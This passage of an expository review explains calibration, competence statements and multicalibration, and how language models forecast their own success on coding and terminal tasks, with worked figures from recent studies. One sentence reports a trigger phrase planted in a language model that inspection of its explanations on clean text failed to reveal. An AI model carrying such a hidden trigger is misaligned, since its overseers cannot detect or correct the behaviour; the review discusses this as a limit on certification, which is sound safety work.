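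The price is labeled data. With |C| groups, the smallest of which makes up a fraction γ of all cases, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs a number of labeled cases of order

$$\frac{\log |C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

This bound grows slowly with the number of groups. Going from 243 groups to a million multiplies it by only 2.5. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45.

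Computing time, however, grows in proportion to the number of groups. A learning algorithm can sometimes search a large collection without checking every group, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that in general this search is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution. Somebody therefore has to supply a list of groups or a family of groups that a program can search. The program must also be able to tell from the recorded data whether a case belongs to a group. If nobody logs when the lens was last cleaned, "dirty lens" can be a group only if the dirt shows in the image.

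Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They began with the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. They formed one set of groups by clustering the questions by topic, and another by having a second language model label the first model's written reasoning for features such as expressing uncertainty or weighing several answers.

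Calibrating by topic alone left large errors. Among computer-security answers with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, the average score was 76.1 percent, close to the 74.7 percent of answers that were right. But the model was right only 50.0 percent of the time when several plausible answers came up in its reasoning, and 90.6 percent of the time otherwise. These figures imply 17 right out of 34 and 48 out of 53, with 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 34 to 66 percent and 80 to 96 percent. The samples are small, and Fedorova and colleagues picked this bin as an illustration, but the difference is too large to plausibly be noise.

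Across four sets of questions, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0 percent compared with using topics alone. But more groups do not always help. Fedorova and colleagues construct a case where an extra group leads the algorithm to merge scores it should have kept apart, which worsens the Brier score. They also say the method's main limitation is that it needs labeled data that represent the intended use. The reasoning groups also exist only after the model has answered, so an operator deciding beforehand whether to use the model for computer security can look up the topic but not how the model will reason.

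### What nobody can promise for a single input

Even if smaller groups are better, statisticians have shown that we cannot, without further assumptions, shrink them until the guarantee holds for each input separately. Their results come from work on prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain an outcome with a stated probability.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The range is right for 95 percent of patients, but it might still be wrong for every patient under 25 if the doctor does better than 95 percent with older ones. Standard methods can guarantee the 95 percent average for any distribution of patients, provided that new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones. But a patient wants a range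 that is right for 95 percent of people exactly like them.

Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) and work by Lei and Wasserman showed that if a method guarantees 95 percent coverage for each individual input under every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. The data contain no other patient with exactly the same measurements, so they would almost certainly look the same whether or not patients with those measurements respond quite differently from everyone else. A method that has to be right in both cases must therefore allow for any response.

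*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the average outcome at a given input, which is Q when outcomes are only right or wrong. *Conformal Prediction* (2020) lists exceptions: someone may know the true distribution or be willing to assume one, or the exact input may recur. Assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes also helps and is often reasonable, but a detector can fail abruptly when the sun enters the frame.

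One compromise is to require intervals that are right for 95 percent of patients in every subgroup that makes up at least 10 percent of all patients. A crude way to do this is to make the intervals right for 99.5 percent of all patients. Even if every miss falls in one such subgroup, the miss rate there is at most 0.5/10, or 5 percent. But the intervals become very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better, because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary sets of people with nothing in common.

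Restricting the subgroups, for example to age bands or to patients similar to a given one, makes useful guarantees possible. The collection of subgroups must be simple relative to the amount of data, and each subgroup must have some minimum size. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) also lists guarantees for groups among the partial ways around the impossibility. Without strong assumptions, then, a guarantee about accuracy has to apply to a region of some size, and somebody has to choose it.

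### Competence statements pay the same price

A competence statement specifies its regions from the start, but the system still has to be tested in each one. Suppose an operator wants to claim that the detector succeeds at least 99 percent of the time at dusk. If the true rate were just under 99 percent, the chance of n successes in a row would be about 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so the operator needs 299 independent trials without a failure to make the claim with 95 percent confidence. With one failure, the total rises to 473 trials.

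The test is also hard to pass, even for a detector that comfortably exceeds the standard. A detector with a true success rate of 99.5 percent has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

If five conditions matter, such as light, rain, road surface, speed and dirt on the lens, and each has three levels, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Running 299 trials in each makes 72,657 trials, which would take about 50 days of continuous testing at one trial a minute. The 95 percent confidence would still apply only to each combination separately. To be 95 percent confident in all 243 claims together, a simple correction raises the requirement to 845 trials per combination, or 205,335 in total. Lowering the claim to 90 percent success, with 95 percent confidence in each combination separately, reduces the requirement to 29 trials per combination, or 7,047 in total.

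Engineers can reduce the number of trials in several ways, but each adds an assumption. The simplest is pooling, in which an engineer picks a combination at random for each of 299 trials. If there are no failures, the result can support a claim about the average success rate across combinations. But a detector that always fails in one of the 243 combinations and never fails elsewhere has an average success rate of 99.6 percent, and it would pass the pooled test 29 percent of the time. The average hides the failing combination, just as calibration over a mix of cases hides failures.

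Targeted testing concentrates trials on the combinations that matter most. If tonight's route involves only six of the combinations, 1,794 trials are enough, as long as the forecast is right. Engineers can also choose combinations so that every pair of levels occurs together at least once. This requires only eleven combinations, or 3,289 trials, but could miss a failure that requires dusk, rain and a dirty lens together.

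The third option is to fit a model. If each condition adds its own effect regardless of the others, 11 numbers describe all 243 combinations: a baseline and two effects for each of the five conditions. The model can then estimate the success rate for combinations that nobody tried. These estimates will be wrong where conditions make each other's effects worse, so their reliability depends on how often that happens.

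### When conditions combine

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested this kind of model. Their "competence envelope" is the region of operating conditions where a system's predictions and its explanations both meet set limits. They describe the conditions by four kinds of stress: drift of the data away from the training data, scarcity of training examples, contamination, and degraded computing resources. If σ and ρ are the levels of two stresses, they write the remaining margin of competence as

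$$g = g_0 - a\sigma - b\rho - c\,\sigma\rho.$$

A positive c means the stresses make each other worse. If c is near zero, an engineer can measure each stress separately and add the effects, without validating every combination.

Shakhovska and colleagues conjectured that stresses would interact. To test this, they combined scarce training data with corrupted labels and measured the effect on prediction error. They estimated c at −0.03 for a model predicting which Telegram posts people would forward, −0.03 for a similar task on Reddit, and +0.03 for breast cancer diagnosis. None of these is clear evidence that the stresses compound. This is encouraging for modeling, but the test covered only one pair of stresses on three datasets. Other pairs, such as rain and darkness for a camera, may well behave differently.

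Additive effects can still push a system below its standard when conditions combine. Suppose the detector is right 98 percent of the time on a dry road in daylight, and dusk and rain each lower that by five percentage points. It meets a 90 percent standard at dusk or in rain, but is right only 88 percent of the time in rain at dusk.

The envelope also shrank because its two requirements failed under different stresses, so a system under both stresses can fail either requirement. In the Telegram data, the model's prediction sets contained the right answer 93 percent of the time in January but only 82 percent by May. Scarce training data hardly affected this figure, but it made the explanations unstable. Their distance from the reference explanation rose from 0.13 to 0.33 as the training set shrank from 4,000 posts to 300.

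### Regions that the system finds for itself

In the examples so far, people have specified the conditions. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) instead use a score to define a classifier's competence region. This "incompetence score", s(x), measures how unfamiliar an input is to the classifier, for instance by its distance from the nearest training examples in the network's feature space. The competence region contains every input with s(x) at or below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the region contained 95 percent of familiar validation data, and the system rejected everything outside it.

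Image classifiers were trained on, for example, photographs, paintings and sketches, then tested on cartoons to create a distribution shift. Combining 32 such tasks with nine classifiers and nine scores gave 2,592 experiments. Accuracy inside the region was usually higher than on the new images as a whole, but in most cases still below accuracy on familiar data.

The hardest case was wildlife photographs from camera locations absent from the training data. Filtering by a nearest-neighbor score raised accuracy by a median of 32 percentage points, but it kept only 37 percent of the images, and accuracy was still 8 points lower than on images from familiar locations. Filtering by the classifier's ordinary confidence kept 85 percent of the images but raised accuracy by only 4 points, which left it 38 points lower than on images from familiar locations.

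Müller and colleagues also tried to set the threshold for a target accuracy. They learned how the error rate depended on the score in familiar data and hoped the relation would hold elsewhere. With the best score, it did in most cases, though the threshold rejected many images. In a few domains, accuracy fell well below the target. Choosing the threshold properly requires the accuracy curve for the new domain, which requires labeled images from that domain. The region also has no description in words, so a dispatcher could check which of tonight's images fall inside it once the vehicle is on the road, but could not use it to tell whether dusk is safe.

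### Categories that nobody tested

In his lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich argues that every classifier should also have a model of its own competence. He lists several threats to competence, including ambiguous inputs, noisy labels and regions with little training data. The hardest threat for both scores and competence statements is what he calls the "novel category problem", where the input belongs to a class missing from the training data.

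Suppose the vehicle also has a classifier that labels each obstacle as a person, a vehicle or a rock, and the obstacle is a deer. All three labels are wrong, so the true probability of success is zero. But the three probabilities must add up to one, so the highest is at least a third and may be 0.99. Temperature scaling cannot bring it below a third. Multicalibration does not help either if the labeled data contain no deer, because there are no errors on deer to correct.

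A table of accuracy by condition also doesn't show what the system was tested on. If all 72,657 trials involved people, vehicles and rocks, "99 percent in daylight" applies only to those three categories, but a reader who sees only the condition and the percentage will assume it covers deer as well.

Shakhovska and colleagues prove more generally that two models can behave identically on all test data and still differ in use, if one relies on a feature that never appears in the tests. For the detector, snow could be such a feature. In their numerical check, the models' outputs matched on every test case, but once the feature appeared, one model was right 82 percent of the time and the other 41 percent. They conclude that certification has to examine how a model reaches its decisions as well as its outputs. But when they planted a trigger phrase in a language model, examining the model's explanations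 on text without the phrase also failed to reveal the trigger.

Novelty detectors offer partial protection. When Müller and colleagues added images of unknown classes to their test sets, scores based on the network's features excluded more of these images from the competence region than scores based on its final outputs. But an image of a deer could still fall inside the region if its features resemble those of a crouching person.

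The more dependable fix is for the statement to list what the tests covered and to label everything else as untested:

> The system has been tested on people, vehicles and rocks, in daylight and at dusk, on dry and wet roads. It has not been tested on animals or anything else not listed here.

People can write such a condition without foreseeing every novelty, and an operator whose route runs through a forest can see the problem before the vehicle leaves. A system that produces scores could do something similar by returning "unfamiliar" instead of a number. Lowering the score would be less useful, because 0.35 could mean a blurred image of a rock or a clear image of something the classifier has no name for. Another look may resolve the blurred image, but the unnamed object requires new labels and a new round of tests.

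## Experiments that look for failures behind good average calibration

Multicalibration and competence statements both depend on someone listing the groups or conditions that matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) worked without such a list, searching the results of 12 language models on four datasets for kinds of input where a model was overconfident or underconfident. In more than a third of the model-dataset combinations, part of the data had a much larger calibration error than the overall figure suggested.

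Three of the four datasets contain multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers general exam subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and MedMCQA covers medicine. For these, the score is the probability the model gives to the answer it picks. The fourth dataset, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the model gives a probability that a human judge preferred the first reply.

### How the search works

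For each case, the method computes a residual, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score. When the obstacle detector from the earlier examples gives a score of 0.9, the residual is +0.1 if the output is correct and −0.9 if it is wrong. A single residual is mostly noise, but averages are informative. The detector is underconfident on the 800 daylight images, where the average residual is +0.08, and overconfident on the 200 dusk images, where it is −0.32. Over all 1,000 images, the average is zero.

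The hard part is to find out which cases to average together when nobody has labeled them "daylight" and "dusk". Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start from the language model's internal representation of each input, which is a long list of numbers. They train a small network, φ, to turn that list into a point in a new space. The estimated error at an input x is then a weighted average of the residuals r of the training cases:

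$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(\varphi(x), \varphi(x_i))\, r_i}{\sum_i K(\varphi(x), \varphi(x_i))}.$$

The weight K is close to 1 for points near φ(x) and close to 0 for distant ones. Training rewards the network for making the squares of these averages large. If the network mixes all the detector's images together, the average is 0 and so is the reward. If it separates dusk from daylight, the reward is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256, the same number as the grouping loss. But the network could raise the reward to 0.09 without learning anything, by placing every image so far from the others that each average is a single residual. To discourage this, a penalty applies when the weights of the neighbors around a point sum to less than 20.

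In a trial on artificial data, 10,000 points fell into three clusters. Confidence was too high in one cluster, too low in another and correct in the third, yet the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors, although it had no access to the cluster labels.

### What it found in language models

The 12 models and four datasets make 48 pairs. For each pair, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar identified two regions of inputs, one for each direction in which the estimated error exceeded 0.05. They measured calibration in each region on separate test cases, using a smoothed version of ECE. In 18 pairs, the worse region had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole test set.

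They report that the worst region in these 18 pairs held 41 percent of test cases on average, but the sizes they list for each pair average about 26 percent and range from 0.7 to 48 percent. The smallest region holds only about eight questions. On either average, most of the regions are too large to dismiss as rare cases.

Any search through many possible regions will find some gap, even in random data. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training and validation labels for six pairs and repeated the whole search 20 times for each.

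| Model | Dataset | Gap | Average gap with shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | HH-RLHF | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| Ministral 3 14B | HH-RLHF | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MedMCQA | 0.084 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | HH-RLHF | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Ministral 3 3B | HH-RLHF | 0.049 | 0.000 |

The real gap is larger than the gap with shuffled labels in every row, so the regions are not just noise. But for the two Qwen models, shuffled labels produce gaps almost half as large as the real ones. The cutoff of 0.06 is about the size of the gap Qwen3 8B shows by chance, so the count of 18 may be somewhat too high.

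Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried two standard recalibration methods, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a curve from scores to observed accuracy that never falls as the score rises. Both improved calibration over the whole test sets, but their results were inconsistent within the overconfident and underconfident regions, and they often made calibration worse on cases where it had been good. A correction based on the estimated local errors reduced miscalibration in both kinds of region and left calibration elsewhere intact. The comparison somewhat favors this correction, since the same estimates also defined the regions.

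In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that models contain useful information that their scores leave out. They trained a predictor of correctness on the internal states of four language models and compared it with a version that could only adjust the original score without changing the ranking of the answers. On yes/no reading questions, the full predictor's Brier score was better by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models. On science questions, the advantage was clear for only one model.

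In several model families, the estimated errors varied more from input to input as the models got larger. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve faster in some domains than in others. However, the gaps don't consistently grow or shrink with model size. On HH-RLHF, the gap rose from 0.083 to 0.132 between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, but for the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters it was 0.011, 0.106 and 0.002.

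All 12 were base models with at most 14 billion parameters, trained to predict text but not trained further to follow instructions or please users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because their scores cover a wider range and earlier work suggested that this further training can damage calibration. The study therefore gives little idea of how large such regions are in the chatbots that most people use.

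### Hidden errors in groups with names

A pooled calibration figure can also hide errors in groups that anyone could have checked. TypeSafe trained its commercial model, Jev, to give calibrated decisions. Jev answers fixed types of question with probabilities and generates no text. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could detect misbehavior in other models' outputs, such as flattery or leaks of private data, by asking it a standard yes/no question on 31 benchmarks.

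Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was good when pooled over all the benchmarks, at 0.047, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Small samples inflate ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of 0.074. However, 24 of the 31 benchmarks had an ECE above the 95th percentile for a perfectly calibrated model, and only one or two would be expected to by chance.

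The errors came mostly from Jev misjudging how common each kind of misbehavior was. Its average probability differed from the true rate by a median of 12.5 percentage points, but some averages were too high and others too low, so the differences largely canceled in the pooled data. Guo and colleagues tried to infer the correct rates from Jev's scores without labels, and this made its decisions worse. Many of the benchmark labels came from other language models and may be wrong, but the error also exceeded the range expected by chance on six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels.

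Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a similar pattern by nationality. They asked the language model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but while calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, it was very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

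The estimated grouping loss in this test was only about 0.002, out of a total Brier score of 0.114. That estimate is a lower bound and weights each group by its size. An engineer who looked only at the summary figure would have had no reason to break the results down by nationality.

More recent models also have this problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which models from six labs stated their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean input and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. GPT-5.6-sol's result is ordinary overconfidence, which an overall calibration test would catch. Fable 5's overconfidence depends on a condition that an operator could look for in advance.

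### Calibration when the cases change

Researchers first studied such failures mainly by changing the data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two standard sets of photographs. They then compared several ways of producing scores on the resulting 80 versions of each set. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly distorted images and a considerably higher one on strongly distorted images, though it was still better than leaving the scores unadjusted.

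Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best under strong distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. But no method reliably gave low confidence to inputs from outside the task. When Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them images from a dataset without digits, most methods gave wrong answers with high confidence.

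In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the grouping loss in 15 vision models and one text model. They used half the data to choose regions and the other half to compare accuracy between those regions.

Most of the vision models had substantial grouping loss on corrupted photographs and on unusual versions of familiar objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, but little or none on ordinary photographs like those used in training. The text model, which had learned to recognize five topics in questions from a website, showed grouping loss on five new topics and no sign of it on the old ones. Recalibration did not change the grouping loss. One vision model, ConvNeXt, was well calibrated afterwards but still strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

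The 2022 results suggest that an operator who stays close to the training data has little to worry about. The later findings on language models are less reassuring, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew their training and test cases at random from the same datasets. However, their language models had learned from general text, so "familiar data" is a less meaningful description for them than for a classifier trained on one set of photographs.

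Later work has been less favorable to ensembles. *Beyond Accuracy* found that they could not make up for the loss of calibration in the tests with simulated cloud on satellite images, where temperature scaling had also failed. It also compared models pretrained on satellite or aerial images with models pretrained on ordinary photographs. On two datasets where all the models received the same color images, both groups had an ECE of about 0.02 in clear conditions. Under heavy cloud, the ECE was 0.44 for the satellite and aerial group and 0.25 for the other. An operator choosing between the groups by their calibration on clear images would have had no warning of this difference.

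Attempts to improve language models' calibration have had mixed results on unfamiliar kinds of data. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give better confidence estimates on math problems, and some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of question, though calibration there remained imperfect. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reduced the average calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the problems changed. But when the kind of math problem changed, a variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the model's unadjusted probabilities.

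Engineers can restore some of the lost calibration if they have examples from the new conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models such as Jev, cites a result that 50 labeled examples can recover most of it. Dey and colleagues used 500 unlabeled examples from the new domain and reduced the squared error by 5 to 16 percent compared with recalibration on the old domain. Both approaches require somebody to notice the shift and collect the examples. Fifty labels may be enough to correct the average, but if a fifth of them come from dusk, only ten help correct the confidence scores at dusk.

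### What miscalibrated scores can still do

The scores can still be useful, because an operator often needs only to know which answers are more likely to be right. If a model's probabilities are all too high by a similar amount, their order can still be correct. When Guo and colleagues kept the half of Jev's decisions with probabilities furthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 0.793 to 0.933. An operator could accept those decisions and send the other half to a person.

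Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, measured this benefit more practically. The Beveridge models answer typed questions about documents, such as whether an invoice exceeds a limit. Jothi ranked the answers from most to least confident and counted how many the model could handle alone before their accuracy fell below 95 percent. The smaller model, Beveridge-Large, could handle 76 percent of 10,238 answers, and Jev could handle 59 percent.

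The five general language models in the comparison could handle none, although some were about as accurate as Jev. Each gave the same maximum confidence to between 23 and 67 percent of its answers, and fewer than 95 percent of those were right. The test could not separate the right answers in such a block from the wrong ones. A well-spread score is therefore very useful, even to an operator who never looks at a reliability diagram.

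Good scores can also help operators catch failures that nobody has described. Beveridge-Large had an ECE of 0.029 on 5,700 questions about business documents, but it was right only 27 percent of the time when asked how late a customer had paid an invoice. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 35 percent of the time. The lateness questions produced 219 wrong answers, but across all the questions, only about 55 answers with a score of 0.8 or more were wrong. At least about three quarters of the lateness errors must therefore have had scores below 0.8, and an operator who reviewed every answer scored below 0.8 would have caught them.

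### What a 95 percent target promises

The 95 percent is an average over the answers the model handles alone, and it applies to the mix of cases in the test. Jothi also reports how accurate Beveridge-Large was when its score was at least 0.8, so we can see what happens when the mix changes. The last row pools the three tests.

| Test | Answers | Share with a score of at least 0.8 | Accuracy of those answers |
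| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business documents | 5,700 | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| Other typed decisions | 2,000 | 14.0% | 97.1% |
| Safety of user requests | 2,538 | 57.0% | 94.2% |
| All | 10,238 | 65% | 97.8% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the pooled accuracy is comfortably above the target. But an operator who uses the model only to judge the safety of user requests would get 94.2 percent accuracy, which is below the target. Handling 76 percent of the answers requires a threshold below 0.8, which lets in answers with lower confidence.

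In general, let kind k make up a share p of the cases. Let h be the fraction of those cases that score above the threshold, and a the accuracy of that fraction. The accuracy of everything the model handles alone is

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k h_k a_k}{\sum_k p_k h_k}.$$

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies for each kind of case, so it stays above 95 percent for every mix of cases only if the accuracy for each kind is above 95 percent. Checking that requires separate results for each kind.

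The formula also applies only to the kinds of cases that were in the test. Beveridge-Pro, the larger model, could handle 69 percent of the pooled answers at the same target. On customer-support messages, which were outside its training domain, it gave 98.8 percent of its answers a score of at least 0.8, but only 88.3 percent of those were right. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a more extreme case, in which a rule for rejecting low-confidence answers accepted nearly all answers under the heaviest simulated cloud, although average accuracy was 15 percent.

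Small changes in the scores can matter too. Dey and colleagues considered a rule that accepts an answer only if its score is at least 0.9. After they adapted one model's scores to harder math problems, its highest score fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers that the rule accepted dropped from 73 percent to zero.

### From a region to a condition

The regions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found are sets of points in a network's learned space. Like the competence regions of Müller and colleagues, they have no description in words, which makes them harder for an operator to plan around than a condition such as "dusk". For Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro, the regions mixed questions from many subjects, so a topic label such as "law" or "physics" would not have described them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked through the images in their regions and thought the split reflected the pictures'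 realism or style, which is plausible but needs its own test.

Suppose a search finds 200 images on which the obstacle detector is overconfident, and an engineer notices that 160 of them show dusk. "Dusk" is still a poor description of the problem if the test set has 800 dusk images and the detector does well on the other 640. An operator who avoids dusk would then cancel many safe runs and still encounter conditions like those in the 40 images that don't show dusk. "Low sun on a wet road" might fit better. To find out, the engineer has to collect new images that match each description and see whether the errors recur.

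A failure region is a set of situations where the system does markedly worse than its average, and an overconfident region may not be one. If the detector gives 0.99 and is right 92 percent of the time, it is overconfident but may still be good enough for the job. A detector that gives 0.6 and is right 60 percent of the time has no calibration error, so a search for miscalibration would miss it. The search also needs labeled examples, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that it may miss failures in groups that the data barely cover.

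Jothi's breakdown of the invoice errors is cruder, since it covers only the 19 kinds of question in the test. But an operator can recognize a late-payment question before giving it to the model, and Jothi recommends calculating the answer with ordinary code instead.

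## Experiments in which models predict their own success on a task

Most of the confidence scores in these experiments rate an answer the model has already produced. Someone who assigns work needs a score earlier. The dispatcher, for example, has to choose a vehicle before the camera has taken any of tonight's images. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) distinguish after-the-fact confidence, a model's estimate that its finished answer is right, from in-advance confidence, its forecast that it will succeed at a task it has not yet attempted.

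Calibration means the same for forecasts as for scores, but a forecast is based on less information. If a programming task succeeds whenever a certain software package installs cleanly, and this happens 70 percent of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7. A score computed after the installation can be close to 0 or 1.

### Forecasts for coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks. For each task, they asked the model for the probability that it would succeed, and separately had it write the program. They allowed no hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast.

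Every model was overconfident, with an average forecast above the share of tasks it solved. Most still did better than chance at separating the tasks they solved from those they failed. This was measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trends. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

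In a second experiment, each model's earnings depended on its forecasts. The model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. An accepted job earned a dollar if the model succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every offer. A model that predicted its successes perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

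Overconfidence can prevent a model from benefiting from its ability to tell easier tasks from harder ones. Suppose each offer earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure. A model forecasts a success rate of 0.9 for half the offers and 0.7 for the rest, but the true rates are 0.65 and 0.35. Both forecasts are above 0.5, so the model accepts every offer and breaks even on average. With forecasts of 0.65 and 0.35, it would accept only the better half and earn an average of 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.15 dollars, or 15 cents, per offer. The tasks are ranked the same way in both cases, so the whole gain comes from calibration.

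In the experiment, each model's input included its earlier offers, attempts and results, so it could take its failures into account. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and kept earning roughly nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

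Even the models that learned kept forecasting success rates above 50 percent after failing half the time. Their acceptance rates fell much further than their forecasts, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. An operator who saw only the forecasts would have missed most of the improvement in those decisions. The improvement also depended on quick, accurate feedback, which many real tasks don't provide.

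### Forecasts during a long task

The third experiment used 499 software-repair tasks that take many tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a command. After each call, Barkan and colleagues asked the model how likely it was to eventually complete the task. They expected the forecasts to improve as the model became familiar with the task. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings separately.

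All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so their AUROC improved at first. But confidence on the failing tasks kept rising, and in the later steps the AUROC fell below where it had started. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling successes from failures as they worked, but only GPT 4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

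A supervisor who plans to step in when a model's confidence drops could miss these failures, since a Sonnet model on its way to failure would have been reporting higher and higher confidence. Several Sonnet models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting an answer and reviewing it, but by then the operator has already paid for the attempt.

The newest models in these experiments, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts for comparison, but they cite a study of trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which language models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. An operator who relies on a colleague's hunch instead of the model's forecast may not be better off.

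### Newer models on terminal tasks

A more recent experiment, in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), used terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to configure systems, repair code or process data. It compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work.

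Each model saw only the task description and gave five forecasts, which Suvarna and colleagues averaged. They estimated the true success rate from up to 32 attempts at each task. TBLite has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 harder ones. In the table, the average forecast is the actual success rate plus the reported gap, rounded.

| Benchmark | Model | Average forecast | Actual success | Gap in points |
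| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 72.8% | 13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55.1% | 22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62.3% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 56% | 31.5% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but not by enough. The forecasts would also mislead an operator choosing between Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Qwen3.5-9B gave higher forecasts on both benchmarks, but its success rate was 13 points lower on TBLite and 10 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

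The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had forecast its own average success rate for every task, the scores would have been about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. All three would have done better with this single forecast, which ignores the task description, though someone would have had to measure the success rate first.

Overconfidence accounts for much of this, but removing it only makes the forecasts about as good as the constant forecast. Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from all its forecasts lowers its Brier score by the square of that average, which gives roughly 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. A correction that also pulled extreme forecasts toward the average might lower the scores further, but the forecasts seem to contain little information about which tasks will succeed.

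The forecasts were more accurate on some tasks than on others. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18 percent chance of success and solved it in 1 of 32 attempts, so the low forecast was a useful warning. On another, it predicted 88 percent and failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88 percent for that task and succeeded 26 times.

### Different questions about the same data

If a model's own forecasts are unreliable, an operator might go by its record on similar work, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using 316 tasks built from 31 data tables on subjects such as finance, medicine and transportation. In each task, the model read one row of a table with a value missing and gave the probability of a particular answer without seeing any solved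 examples ("zero-shot").

Most of the tasks are variants that share a table but require the model to predict different columns. In a health survey, for instance, one task might be to predict whether a person smokes, and another whether their blood pressure is above the median.

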